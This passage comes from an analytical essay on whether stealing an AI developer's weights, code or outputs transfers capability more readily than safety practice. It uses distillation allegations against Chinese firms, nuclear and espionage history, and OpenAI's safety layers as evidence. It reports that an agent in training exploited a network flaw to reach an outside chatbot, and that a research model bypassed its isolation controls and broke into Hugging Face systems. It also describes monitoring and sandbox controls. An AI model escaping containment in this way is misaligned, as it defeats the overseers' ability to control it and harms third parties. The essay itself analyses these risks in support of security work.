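These numbers depend on the theft being complete and on the thief being able to apply every method at once, with different machines and data. That second assumption overstates the thief's gain the most. The numbers also depend on each method saving the same proportion in a small run as in a large one, although some methods help only in large runs. And they are based on an average over many models, while a single company might have found much more or less than the average in sixteen months.

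The rival may have less computing power as well as older methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that developers have increased the computing used in frontier training runs about fivefold a year. If a rival is sixteen months behind on that trend, its largest run is about 8.5 times smaller than the originator's. Together with the factor of four from older methods, this puts the rival about 34 times behind. Even if it stole every method, its largest run would still be about 8.5 times smaller.

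Stealing the weights removes all 34, but only for one model, and the advantage shrinks with time. If the computing needed halves every eight months, a developer could train an equally capable model sixteen months later with a quarter of the original computing, using the methods available by then. A thief can keep up by continuing to steal weights, but will fall behind after a single theft.

### Outputs

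Most of the public evidence about the theft of AI technology concerns distillation, perhaps because it happens on the originator's servers, where the originator can watch it. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher" and can come close to its performance, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A company distilling its own model can look inside the teacher and run it as much as it likes, but an outsider can only send requests and keep the answers.

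Even so, distillers can use a stronger model's answers for more than imitation. CNAS describes distillers having the model write new training tasks, spell out its reasoning step by step, or remove errors from existing data. They can also have it grade their own model's attempts. Sums are easy to check, but judging whether a large program has been converted into another programming language without breaking it takes a strong model, which a weaker developer may not have.

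Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed account by a company. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It does not sell Claude in China, and it alleged that the three companies gained access through resellers.

MiniMax's exchanges, more than 13 million of them, focused on coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during this campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges also covered coding and tools, along with data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 were mainly about reasoning and grading. DeepSeek also had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions into versions that would get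 past censorship. Anthropic thinks this was meant to teach DeepSeek's models to avoid such topics. If so, DeepSeek was choosing which behaviour to copy as well as which skills.

CNAS compares the amount of data taken with the amount DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek trained R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples. CNAS concludes that even a third of the total would exceed R1's examples "by orders of magnitude". That is an overstatement, because by these estimates a third of the total is 8 to 21 times as much. The three companies also took unequal shares. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's exchanges contained about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's examples, while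 MiniMax's share was very large. Both comparisons count only the exchanges Anthropic detected.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, as well as the companies that Anthropic had named, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

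Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but R1 came out in January 2025 and those two models came out that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or made a mistake. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away for anyone to use. They also say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this is an inference and that they present no direct evidence of state direction.

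None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state newspaper *Global Times*. The spokesperson's response defends distillation more than it denies it, and doesn't mention the fake accounts.

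Independent researchers have had doubts too. Shen (2026) reported in July that several saw no evidence that Moonshot had distilled K3, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations (*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The advisory has since provided a specific allegation, but no logs that an outsider could check. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

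### What distillation cannot supply

It is easier to show that a company distilled a model than to say how much it gained, and DeepSeek is the obvious example. The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data, but they don't estimate that cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, among which they count distillation. A year before Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distillation, Amodei saw nothing unusual in DeepSeek's costs and was worried because it had matched the engineering innovations of the American companies.

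According to CNAS, outsiders can't settle how much distillation helps because they would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and they have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars needed. Comparing finished models does not help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of software engineering than on abstract puzzles, which is what one would expect if distillers had targeted coding skills, but also if the companies had spent their own limited computing on skills that customers pay for. CNAS argues that competitive firms would not distil on this scale if they gained nothing from it. But buying answers is cheap next to a training run, so even a modest gain would make it worthwhile.

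Whatever the gain, a distiller must already be a developer. Answers from Claude are training material for a model that somebody else must design, pay for and train on a vast amount of other text. They improve the skills that the distiller thought to ask about. A model that a company keeps for its own staff, such as Anthropic's Model 2, is out of reach unless someone leaks a working credential. American companies also hide much of their models' step-by-step reasoning, although distillers sometimes trick a model into writing it out.

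In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that distillation lets foreign actors release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). "Appear" is a fair word, because a distilled model can do well on the skills it copied and less well on others. Kratsios and Anthropic both add that the original's guardrails may not survive the copying. Whether they do depends on where the safety measures are, in the model and around it.

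Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further and said that the Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" by distilling. That is roughly right for a model that only imitates another's outputs. It is less clear when a company uses Claude to grade its own model's attempts, because the model then learns from its successes, and recognising a good solution is often easier than finding one. A model trained this way might in time outdo Claude at some tasks.

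### How far the premise holds

Premise 1 is about "most" of a company's capability, which could mean what the company can do now or its ability to keep making better models. Nearly everything a company's best model can do today is in its weights, so the premise is close to true of what the company can do now. It is only partly true of the ability to make better models. That ability depends partly on the company's insights, many of which are easy to copy, but also on its chips and on people who know which experiments to run next. Outputs fit the premise least well, because they give some of the model's skills to rivals who could already train a good model without them, and almost nothing to anyone else.

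Stolen weights can also widen the thief's safety gap more suddenly than stolen insights or outputs, by taking the thief from last year's capability to this year's overnight. A thief who takes insights or outputs still has to train a model, which usually takes months, and the staff who train it will see some of what goes wrong along the way.

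## The know-how a thief may lack

Training a new model from stolen code or insights takes skill, and some of that skill may not be recorded in the files. This is the most serious objection to premise 1. If much of a company's capability consists of its staff's judgement, theft transfers capability poorly, as it does safety practice. The thief's safety gap would then widen less than the argument predicts, and might not widen at all.

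Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence for the objection, because several states have tried to build a bomb from another state's plans.

### Building a bomb from someone else's plans

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, of the University of Edinburgh, asked whether the world could "uninvent" the bomb. They reasoned that if building one takes tacit knowledge, a long enough pause would let that knowledge die out with the people who had it. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and compared their accounts with histories of the weapons programmes. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted their 1995 article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*.

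Even the designers of the first atomic bombs underestimated the practical work. Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller that once they had enough plutonium, putting a bomb together would be easy. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of their effort went into implosion, which uses explosives to crush a ball of plutonium evenly from every side. They had to learn to mould the explosives without cracks or bubbles and to set them off at almost the same instant.

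In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a refugee physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the implosion bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, was already working on his own design but decided that copying the American one was safer. Officials questioned why he needed as many as seventy people, but he ended up needing many times that number. His engineers had to work out for themselves how to cast large, uniform pieces of explosive and how to fire them together. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, although it spared the team from trying several approaches in parallel. The Soviet Union tested its copy in 1949, four years after the documents arrived, which was slightly longer than the original had taken.

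Britain had Fuchs himself and about twenty others who had worked at Los Alamos. A 1946 American law ended the collaboration, and the British team had left its written records behind, so it compiled a manual from memory. Fuchs was especially helpful, because his spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work. Yet nobody on the team knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The explosive charges shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the engineers filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The team also worried that the bomb might become supercritical while the crew assembled it in flight, so it changed the design at the bomb's core. In 1944 British planners had expected to need fewer than 400 people for both reactors and weapons, but by the start of 1952 more than 1,000 were working on weapons alone. The first British test came that year, five years after the project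 began.

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal, Dennis concludes from these two cases that tacit knowledge "didn't so much move as it was invented anew". But the time each project took is weak evidence on its own, because both states also had to build the industry that produces plutonium, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit they can't tell how long the design work would have taken if they hadn't had to.

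Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, avoids this difficulty because it could draw on the national stock of nuclear material. It opened in September 1952, and staff with the right clearance could read whatever Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and the first explosion was so weak that it left the bomb's tower standing. Dennis attributes the failures largely to missing skill. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and both devices used an untried core material, uranium hydride. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the foreign programmes, two of which did set out to copy, all seem to have succeeded at their first test. Livermore's failures are therefore evidence that written knowledge doesn't make people good at inventing, but weaker evidence that it doesn't help them copy.

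The designers described work that depended on experience. Their computer programs had up to a million lines, yet they considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. They relied on experienced colleagues to judge which parts of a program to trust. A new designer, even one with a background in the relevant physics, needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one interviewee's count, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another interviewee had tried to put what designers knew into a classified textbook but failed because "it's too dynamic".

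Weapons designers had a reason to say that their craft depends on practice, since this was a good argument against the nuclear test ban they were resisting. MacKenzie and Spinardi considered this motive, but found that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban also accepted that tacit knowledge mattered. So did computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

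Later programmes could buy much of the equipment, and some had better documents. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb it had already tested successfully. Pakistan still took several years to master implosion. Dennis, relying on news reports, writes that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and judges that the gift hardly speeded up Pakistan's programme.

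The missing knowledge can be very small. Iranian engineers lost a significant number of centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute, before they found out why. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) explains that technicians had assembled the machines with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that were enough to unbalance the rotors. Finding out that they needed fabric gloves probably delayed the programme by some weeks but did not stop it.

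Dennis reaches much the same conclusion about tacit knowledge in general. A programme that lacks it will probably fail more often in its early stages, spend more and take longer, but the gap will rarely stop it. He calls this a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, and values the delay because it gives governments time to act.

China's carbon fibre industry is a slower, civilian example. China made carbon fibre a priority in its 2011 five-year plan, and its firms legally bought foreign equipment, took over foreign companies and hired consultants. Stewart (2016), in *Examining intangible controls*, reports that they could still make only the most common industrial grades in quantity. Industry experts told him that the difficulty was in combining all the ingredients, and that the firms would have to improve step by step.

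There is evidence on the other side. In the secret "Nth Country Experiment", Livermore asked three young physicists, chosen for their ignorance of nuclear weapons, to design one from unclassified information. They succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They only had to produce a design, though, and the Soviet and British teams struggled most with manufacturing. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995) also conceded that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa to some extent did.

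### What East Germany gained by spying

The bomb-builders were making something new to them, but industrial spies more often steal improvements to things their country already makes. The best evidence on that kind of theft comes from East Germany. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated how much East German industry benefited from information from informants in the West between 1970 and 1989.

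Their working paper of the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the data and method at length. The foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, kept a database of scientific and technical material that its informants sent in, and it survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. The database lists 189,725 items, each with a date, a source and keywords, which Glitz and Meyersson used to assign the items to sixteen industries. Computers and electronics received by far the most. In November 1986, for example, someone at the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena ordered documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and in 1988 several informants delivered parts of the order.

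For each industry they then calculated total factor productivity (TFP), a measure of how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They compared the change in the gap between West and East over three years with the number of items that had arrived in the three years before. In simplified form, the equation is:

change in gap = *ρ* × (items ÷ output) + *η* × (patent gap) − *θ* × (existing gap) + industry and year effects

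Patents are a proxy for each country's own research. The industry and year effects control for anything that made one industry grow unusually fast throughout, or that affected all industries in one year. If spying helped the East catch up, *ρ* should be negative. The working paper's preferred estimate was −0.049. The standard deviation of the information flow was 1.4 items per million euros of output, and an increase of that size was associated with a narrowing of the gap by about 0.049 × 1.4, or roughly seven percentage points, over three years. The figure in the published version was 7.3 points, according to a summary by ITIF (2022), an American think tank.

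The Stasi may have sent more spies after industries that were about to fall behind, or spies may have found more to steal where the West was advancing fastest. Either would distort the estimate. Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only the variation that came from informants already in place in 1970, and again using the gaps that informants left when they stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects than the original, but the differences were not statistically significant. They also tested whether Stasi reports appeared to explain the gap between West Germany and eighteen other countries that never received the reports. Almost none of those results differed significantly from zero, as one would hope.

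The published paper concludes that without the spying, East German productivity as a share of West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper put West German productivity in 1989 at 189 per cent above the East's, which means the East was at about 35 per cent of the Western level. A 13.3 per cent reduction would have put it at about 30 per cent, so two decades of successful espionage had closed a small part of the gap.

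East Germany also benefited more where it was already close to the West. In the quarter of cases where it was closest, the working paper's estimate of *ρ* was −0.388. In the quarter where it was furthest behind, the estimate was −0.032, too small to distinguish from zero. Glitz and Meyersson think that only the more advanced industries had enough absorptive capacity to make good use of the information they received. Most of the benefit came from items that the Stasi had graded "very valuable", which made up less than 3 per cent of those it graded. Items it graded as poor also seem to have helped, so either the grading or the estimate is rough. Glitz and Meyersson also found that espionage tended to displace East Germany's own research.

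These results fit the nuclear cases better than they might appear to. Stolen knowledge helps people most when they can already nearly do the work. Stolen documents helped the Soviet team avoid some dead ends, but the team still had to do most of the work. An East German engineer who already made circuits, however, could use a document about a better circuit.

### The skill in a training run

Part of the skill of training a frontier model is choosing experiments. A company can't test every idea at full size, so researchers try ideas on small models and guess which improvements will carry over to a large one. A stolen training recipe contains the ideas that worked, but it does little to help the thief choose which ideas to try next.

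Rescuing training runs that go wrong also takes skill. Training uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Chips break, and sometimes the model's error jumps for no obvious reason. Staff must decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier saved copy, change a setting or give up. If a billion-dollar run lasts a hundred days, each day of delay costs $10 million. An engineer who has seen the same jump before can save a good deal of money, but what they learned may not be written down anywhere.

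Knowing what failed also helps, but published science mostly leaves this out. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives an example of what is lost. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failed attempts to make chemical compounds, and it was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. An AI company's failures are easier to steal than a chemist's, however, because its computers log experiments as they run. A thief who copies the logs learns what failed, although perhaps not why.

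The same applies to code. *PRAXIS* (2026), which describes a system that gives coding agents knowledge about a particular project, reports that such agents fail when a project depends on conventions nobody has documented. In one case, a function had to respect an unwritten agreement between parts of the software. The agent could not find the agreement by searching the code, and it confidently submitted a tidy solution that failed every test. Human newcomers make the same mistake, but they can ask a colleague, which a thief who takes the originator's training code cannot do.

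All this suggests that know-how matters in AI, but it doesn't show how much. The best indirect evidence is what companies pay for people who have it.

### What the competition for researchers shows

Companies compete hard for the people who write AI code, which suggests that the code doesn't contain everything that matters. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Schneier 2026, *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*). Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (August 2026) lists Noam Shazeer, who left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate who left it for Anthropic. Four co-founders of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab left within a year. Axios adds that constant departures hurt research because it depends on trust, institutional knowledge, and teams that stay together.

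Still, the pay is weaker evidence than it looks. A $250 million offer over four years is $62.5 million a year. A researcher who finds a way to save 6.25 per cent of the computing in a single billion-dollar run saves the company that much, and the method might fit in a few lines of code. Companies may therefore be paying for insights that a thief could copy rather than for judgement that can't be copied. They may also want to keep a researcher from a rival or impress investors.

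Schneier, who wrote the essay with Nathan Sanders, thinks the companies are making a mistake, because most important advances come from teams and well-run institutions rather than lone geniuses. If so, a rival who hires one star gets only part of the know-how, and a thief who hires nobody gets even less.

People carry capability with them. In the 1930s, Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on its cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, but according to Dennis other laboratories often could not build one without one of Lawrence's students. Even Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimenter in Washington, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure he succeeded. In AI, Axios reports that OpenAI employs over 400 former Apple employees and that Apple has sued it over its recruiting. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out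 of people it was considering hiring.

States have generally found it harder to hire foreigners than companies have. Carrigan found that successful nuclear programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work, and instead sent their own scientists to train abroad and brought them home. Iran may be an exception, since Dennis reports that it seems to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist, Vyacheslav Danilenko, to help with fast detonators. The pattern suggests that a state wanting AI know-how would do better to place students and junior engineers in foreign laboratories, which would also be harder to detect, than to lure away a famous researcher.

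### Weights need little of this know-how

The objection applies mainly to thieves who want to build models. Someone who steals finished weights can use the model without having to fix a failing training run or choose experiments. Fuchs handed over drawings, whereas stolen weights are more like a finished bomb, or the TEA laser that one British laboratory bought ready-made, except that the thief can copy the weights at will.

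Serving the model and building a harness for it still take skill, but the skills are common in the industry. Many companies make money by running openly published models that others developed.

A thief also learns little from the weights about how to make the next model, as Banerjee points out in the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* This limits how long the theft widens the safety gap, but does not narrow the gap on the first day.

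### The likeliest thieves already have engineers

Iraq, Libya and Pakistan were short of nuclear engineers, but the likeliest thieves of frontier AI have better access to the expertise they would need. The intelligence services of large states can pass stolen material to their own country's AI companies. The companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude train large models themselves. Their staff have already rescued failing training runs on smaller budgets, and they know what most of the original developer's code is for.

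A developer only a few months behind resembles the East German industries that were technologically close to the West, where stolen information did the most good. But it would soon have reached the same capability unaided, so the theft saves it only months, whereas a government with no AI industry might gain years of progress from the same file. That government has the most to gain from the know-how but is the least able to use it. Weights are the exception, because both can use them.

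Skilled staff do not remove all delay. Soviet physicists were among the most sophisticated in Europe, and Stalin gave them whatever priority they needed. They still took four years to build an atomic bomb, partly because the obstacles were in manufacturing rather than physics. An AI company that is good at training models on one kind of chip may have nearly as much trouble using stolen code written for another kind.

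### The stolen model as a source of know-how

Unlike a stolen bomb blueprint, a stolen model can do some of the technical work itself, such as writing code, diagnosing a failing program and suggesting experiments. If it does these things well, the thief gets part of the missing skill along with the capability, and tacit knowledge protects the original developer less than it did with nuclear weapons.

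Banerjee thinks this is one of the better reasons to steal an unreleased model. The example in the post is an imaginary model that makes AI research five times as fast. If a rival is sixteen months behind and doesn't have the model, it falls four months further behind every month, because it makes one month of progress at the old rate while the originator makes five. If it steals the model, both advance at the new rate and the gap stops growing. The thief can then make sixteen months of progress at the old rate in 3.2 months, provided it has as much computing for experiments as the originator, which it probably doesn't.

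The speed-up is invented, but developers do use AI this way, as Anthropic's work with Model 2 and MiniMax's with M2.7 show. OpenAI is reportedly rehiring the researcher Lilian Weng to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems. Axios also found that some researchers, who have a financial interest in guessing right, think their bargaining power may not last because AI will do more of their work.

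Models also absorb some tacit knowledge in training. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that further training lets a model predict people's preferences beyond what it can put into words, as an experienced editor can spot a bad page before explaining what is wrong with it. The weights may therefore hold some of the originator's judgement, which a thief would get even if no one had written it down. Banerjee adds that a model trained on a company's internal documents might reveal trade secrets to anyone who asked the right questions.

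There is also evidence on the sceptics' side. The same paper predicts that gaps in tacit knowledge will hold AI back on the hardest tasks, and recommends teaching models in ways that resemble apprenticeship. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* cites a 2025 experiment by Ding and Li in which language models in simulated research could extend known results but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. That paper attributes this to a published record that leaves out failures, and predicts that models will struggle to find ideas that contradict what they have read.

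Recent mathematics counts against the last point. Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which many mathematicians had hoped to prove, but the counterexample was quick to check. Checking whether a new training method works at full scale may take a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief with fewer chips can do fewer such checks. Models should therefore help a thief most where mistakes are quick to detect, such as fixing serving software or porting code to different chips, and least with the large, risky training runs that separate the leading companies from the rest.

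*PRAXIS* suggests another limit. At the originator, people who know the unwritten conventions work alongside the model and can correct it. A thief who uses the stolen model on stolen code lacks those people, and the model may not detect that anything is missing. A thief who uses it on their own code, with their own staff, avoids most of this problem, so here too theft most helps those who already have a team.

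Some of this protection is temporary. As companies hand more research to models, their staff have to write down goals, results and corrections that they would once have shared in conversation, and the models' work leaves logs. Knowledge that could once leave a company only with its staff is now accumulating on servers, where it can be stolen. Collins and Thorne would probably reply that the most important conversations will stay among people, and they may be right for a while. But premise 1 is becoming more true each year for the ordinary craft of running experiments.

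### When a thief learns half the trade

Iraq's bomb programme is a counterexample to the objection's assumption that a thief who lacks know-how simply ends up with less capability, and therefore a smaller safety gap. From the mid-1970s Iraq gathered a large technical literature and bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, its great weakness was a shortage of skilled people. By 1991 it had produced at least five designs but no bomb.

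The Iraqi designers probably wanted a weapon small enough for a Scud missile, which left room for much less explosive than the early American bombs had used. They seem to have doubted that they could make so little explosive crush the core evenly, so they planned a core far closer to a chain reaction than Western experts thought wise. A fire or a minor knock might have set it off, and one inspector worried about being nearby if it fell off a desk.

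Lack of skill delayed Iraq and also made the weapon more dangerous to its owners. A thief who trains a stolen model further might similarly raise its scores on coding or hacking tests but lack the experience to recognise that its behaviour has become worse. At the developer that built the model, the people with that experience may be the same engineers who know how to rescue a failing training run.

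## Where safety resides at an AI developer

Premise 2 is that most of a company's safety practice exists in people and institutions. The main objection is that companies also write much of it down, so a thorough thief could take it too.

### Rules, devices and culture

Safety culture seems the hardest part of safety practice to put in a file. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. INSAG defined it in IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes of an organisation and its staff which make sure that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance", ahead of everything else.

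INSAG describes safety culture as having two parts. Managers supply a framework, which includes a stated policy, clear responsibilities and enough experienced staff that nobody has to rush, and people at every level respond to it. INSAG thought that good practices were not enough if people applied them "mechanically", and it expected every organisation to say that it was already doing all this. It therefore added questions for organisations to ask themselves, which it did not want used as a yes-or-no checklist. Seven years later, the IAEA (1998) wrote that the definition of safety culture was widely known but admitted that nobody had adequately summarised how to apply it.

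A safety culture is different from a safety device or a safety rule. OpenAI has a device, a central system that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of someone's decision to intervene. It also has a rule, set out in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that staff should pause an activity if monitoring raises a highest-priority alert and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Neither will help much if staff, at three in the morning with an expensive training run at stake, persuade themselves that the alarm is false.

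On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training on search tasks found a flaw in its environment's network settings and used it to put questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work did not stop for 2.5 hours, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A 35-second switch does not shorten the time before someone decides to use it. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause. That was a large sacrifice to make over some questions to a chatbot, and willingness to make it is roughly what INSAG meant by an overriding priority.

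### How NASA kept its rules and lost the habit

An organisation can lose its safety culture without dropping any of its rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas burned through.

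Vaughan found that managers at the American space agency, NASA, had followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they had broken them to keep to the schedule. The design allowed for no hot-gas damage to the rings. When engineers found a scorched ring after a flight in 1981, they investigated, worked out how much more damage the joint could stand, and recorded the risk as acceptable. Later flights came back with worse damage. Each time, the engineers repeated the calculations, took the results through the formal review that preceded every launch, and accepted a little more damage. Each step was reasonable if one accepted the step before it, and Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance.

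On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against flying with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. NASA's managers asked for data showing that cold caused the damage to the rings. The engineers could not supply it, partly because gas had also leaked past the rings on a warm flight. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private and withdrew the advice. The engineers had a strong sense that things were going the wrong way, but the procedure required numbers and had no way to take account of their tacit knowledge.

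The presidential commission that investigated the accident put more weight than Vaughan does on managers who failed to pass the engineers' concerns upwards. But the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's reading. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch, and because foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance matter. NASA had had the commission's report for nearly seventeen years by then and still had not kept the lesson of its own accident, so someone who steals an AI company's documents should not expect to gain its safety practice just by having them.

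The case also shows that the safety culture a thief leaves behind may be weaker than it looks, because a company can get used to its own warnings.

### Seven layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four protections currently used at the company, one of the largest AI developers. OpenAI tries to make the model behave as intended (alignment), limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach (sandboxing), blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors for bad behaviour so staff can step in. If one protection fails, the others should prevent or reduce the harm.

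According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring while it trains a model, because it does not think alignment alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm. It relies more on alignment once employees use the model in their ordinary work, where the model can access the internal Slack and the company's source code, and still more after public release.

Of the four protections, only alignment is contained in the model's weights, and OpenAI relies on it least during research. A model at that stage has not finished the safety training and review that OpenAI requires for release, so a thief who takes it may get a model whose alignment is unfinished.

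OpenAI has two more reasons for being stricter in research than after release. Researchers sometimes use larger set-ups than customers do, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI combined to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Both reasons would apply to a thief who ran the same model intensively. In July 2026, during a security test, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release bypassed the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone does not contain a capable model.

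The table breaks a developer's safety practice into smaller parts and adds the people who interpret results and make decisions. A "weight thief" has only the weights, while a "code thief" has the company's code and internal documents.

| Layer | Is it written down? | Does a weight thief get it? | Does a code thief get it? | Could the thief use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour trained into the weights | Not in words | Yes | Only the recipe for it | Yes, unless they train it away |
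| Written specification of that behaviour | Yes, and often public | Anyone can read a public one | Yes | Yes, with a team that trains models |
| Filters, sandboxes and monitoring | Yes, as code and small trained models | No | Mostly | Yes, with spare chips and staff to answer alerts |
| Evaluation code | Yes, and partly public | Only the public part | Yes | They can run it |
| Judgement that reads the results | In small part | No | Past reports only | Only by hiring or training testers |
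| Release decisions and the power to stop | The procedure is | No | The procedure only | Only if someone in charge accepts a refusal |
| Incident response | The plan is | No | The plan and some past cases | Only with staff and logs of their own |

### What the weights contain

A model's trained behaviour is the best evidence that theft can transfer safety along with capability, although a thief who has the weights can cheaply train the model's refusals away.

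Anthropic wrote in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses in training that Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights. If that worked, it would be the only part of a developer's safety practice that a theft would trigger.

The thief decides what the model reads, so strong evidence of the theft may never reach it. Even if it does, Anthropic has written that Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work, try to escape, or resist retraining. There is a good reason for this rule, since a model that fights its operators whenever it concludes that they are illegitimate would be dangerous if it were wrong. But a model that follows the constitution will then stop work and let the thief retrain it.

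The constitution is public, so a thief who trains models could train one to follow it. But the text leaves out most of what a developer learns in trying to get a model to follow it, such as which training examples made the model preachy and which had no effect on long tasks.

Developers can also make a model safer by filtering dangerous material out of its pretraining data, the text from which it first learns. The model then never learns that material, whereas refusal training teaches it not to share what it knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion weights on data from which automatic filters had removed material on dangerous biology. The models then resisted further training on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. Filtering did not noticeably harm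 their other abilities, but they could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them.

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a less encouraging result when it assessed the same method in protein models. It found the method effective and selective, but not necessarily durable once someone trains the model further. This and the earlier result can both be true, because a protein model is a different sort of system from a chatbot.

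Even where filtering lasts, the argument about theft largely holds, because a filtered model has less dangerous capability to steal but carries no more safety practice than before. Developers can also filter out only knowledge they are willing to leave out of their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models for their programming skill, which overlaps heavily with skill at breaking into computers, so they could hardly filter that out.

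### What passes through distillation

A distiller has only the model's answers. Training another model on them may transfer the original's values as well as its skills, depending on whether the two models are related.

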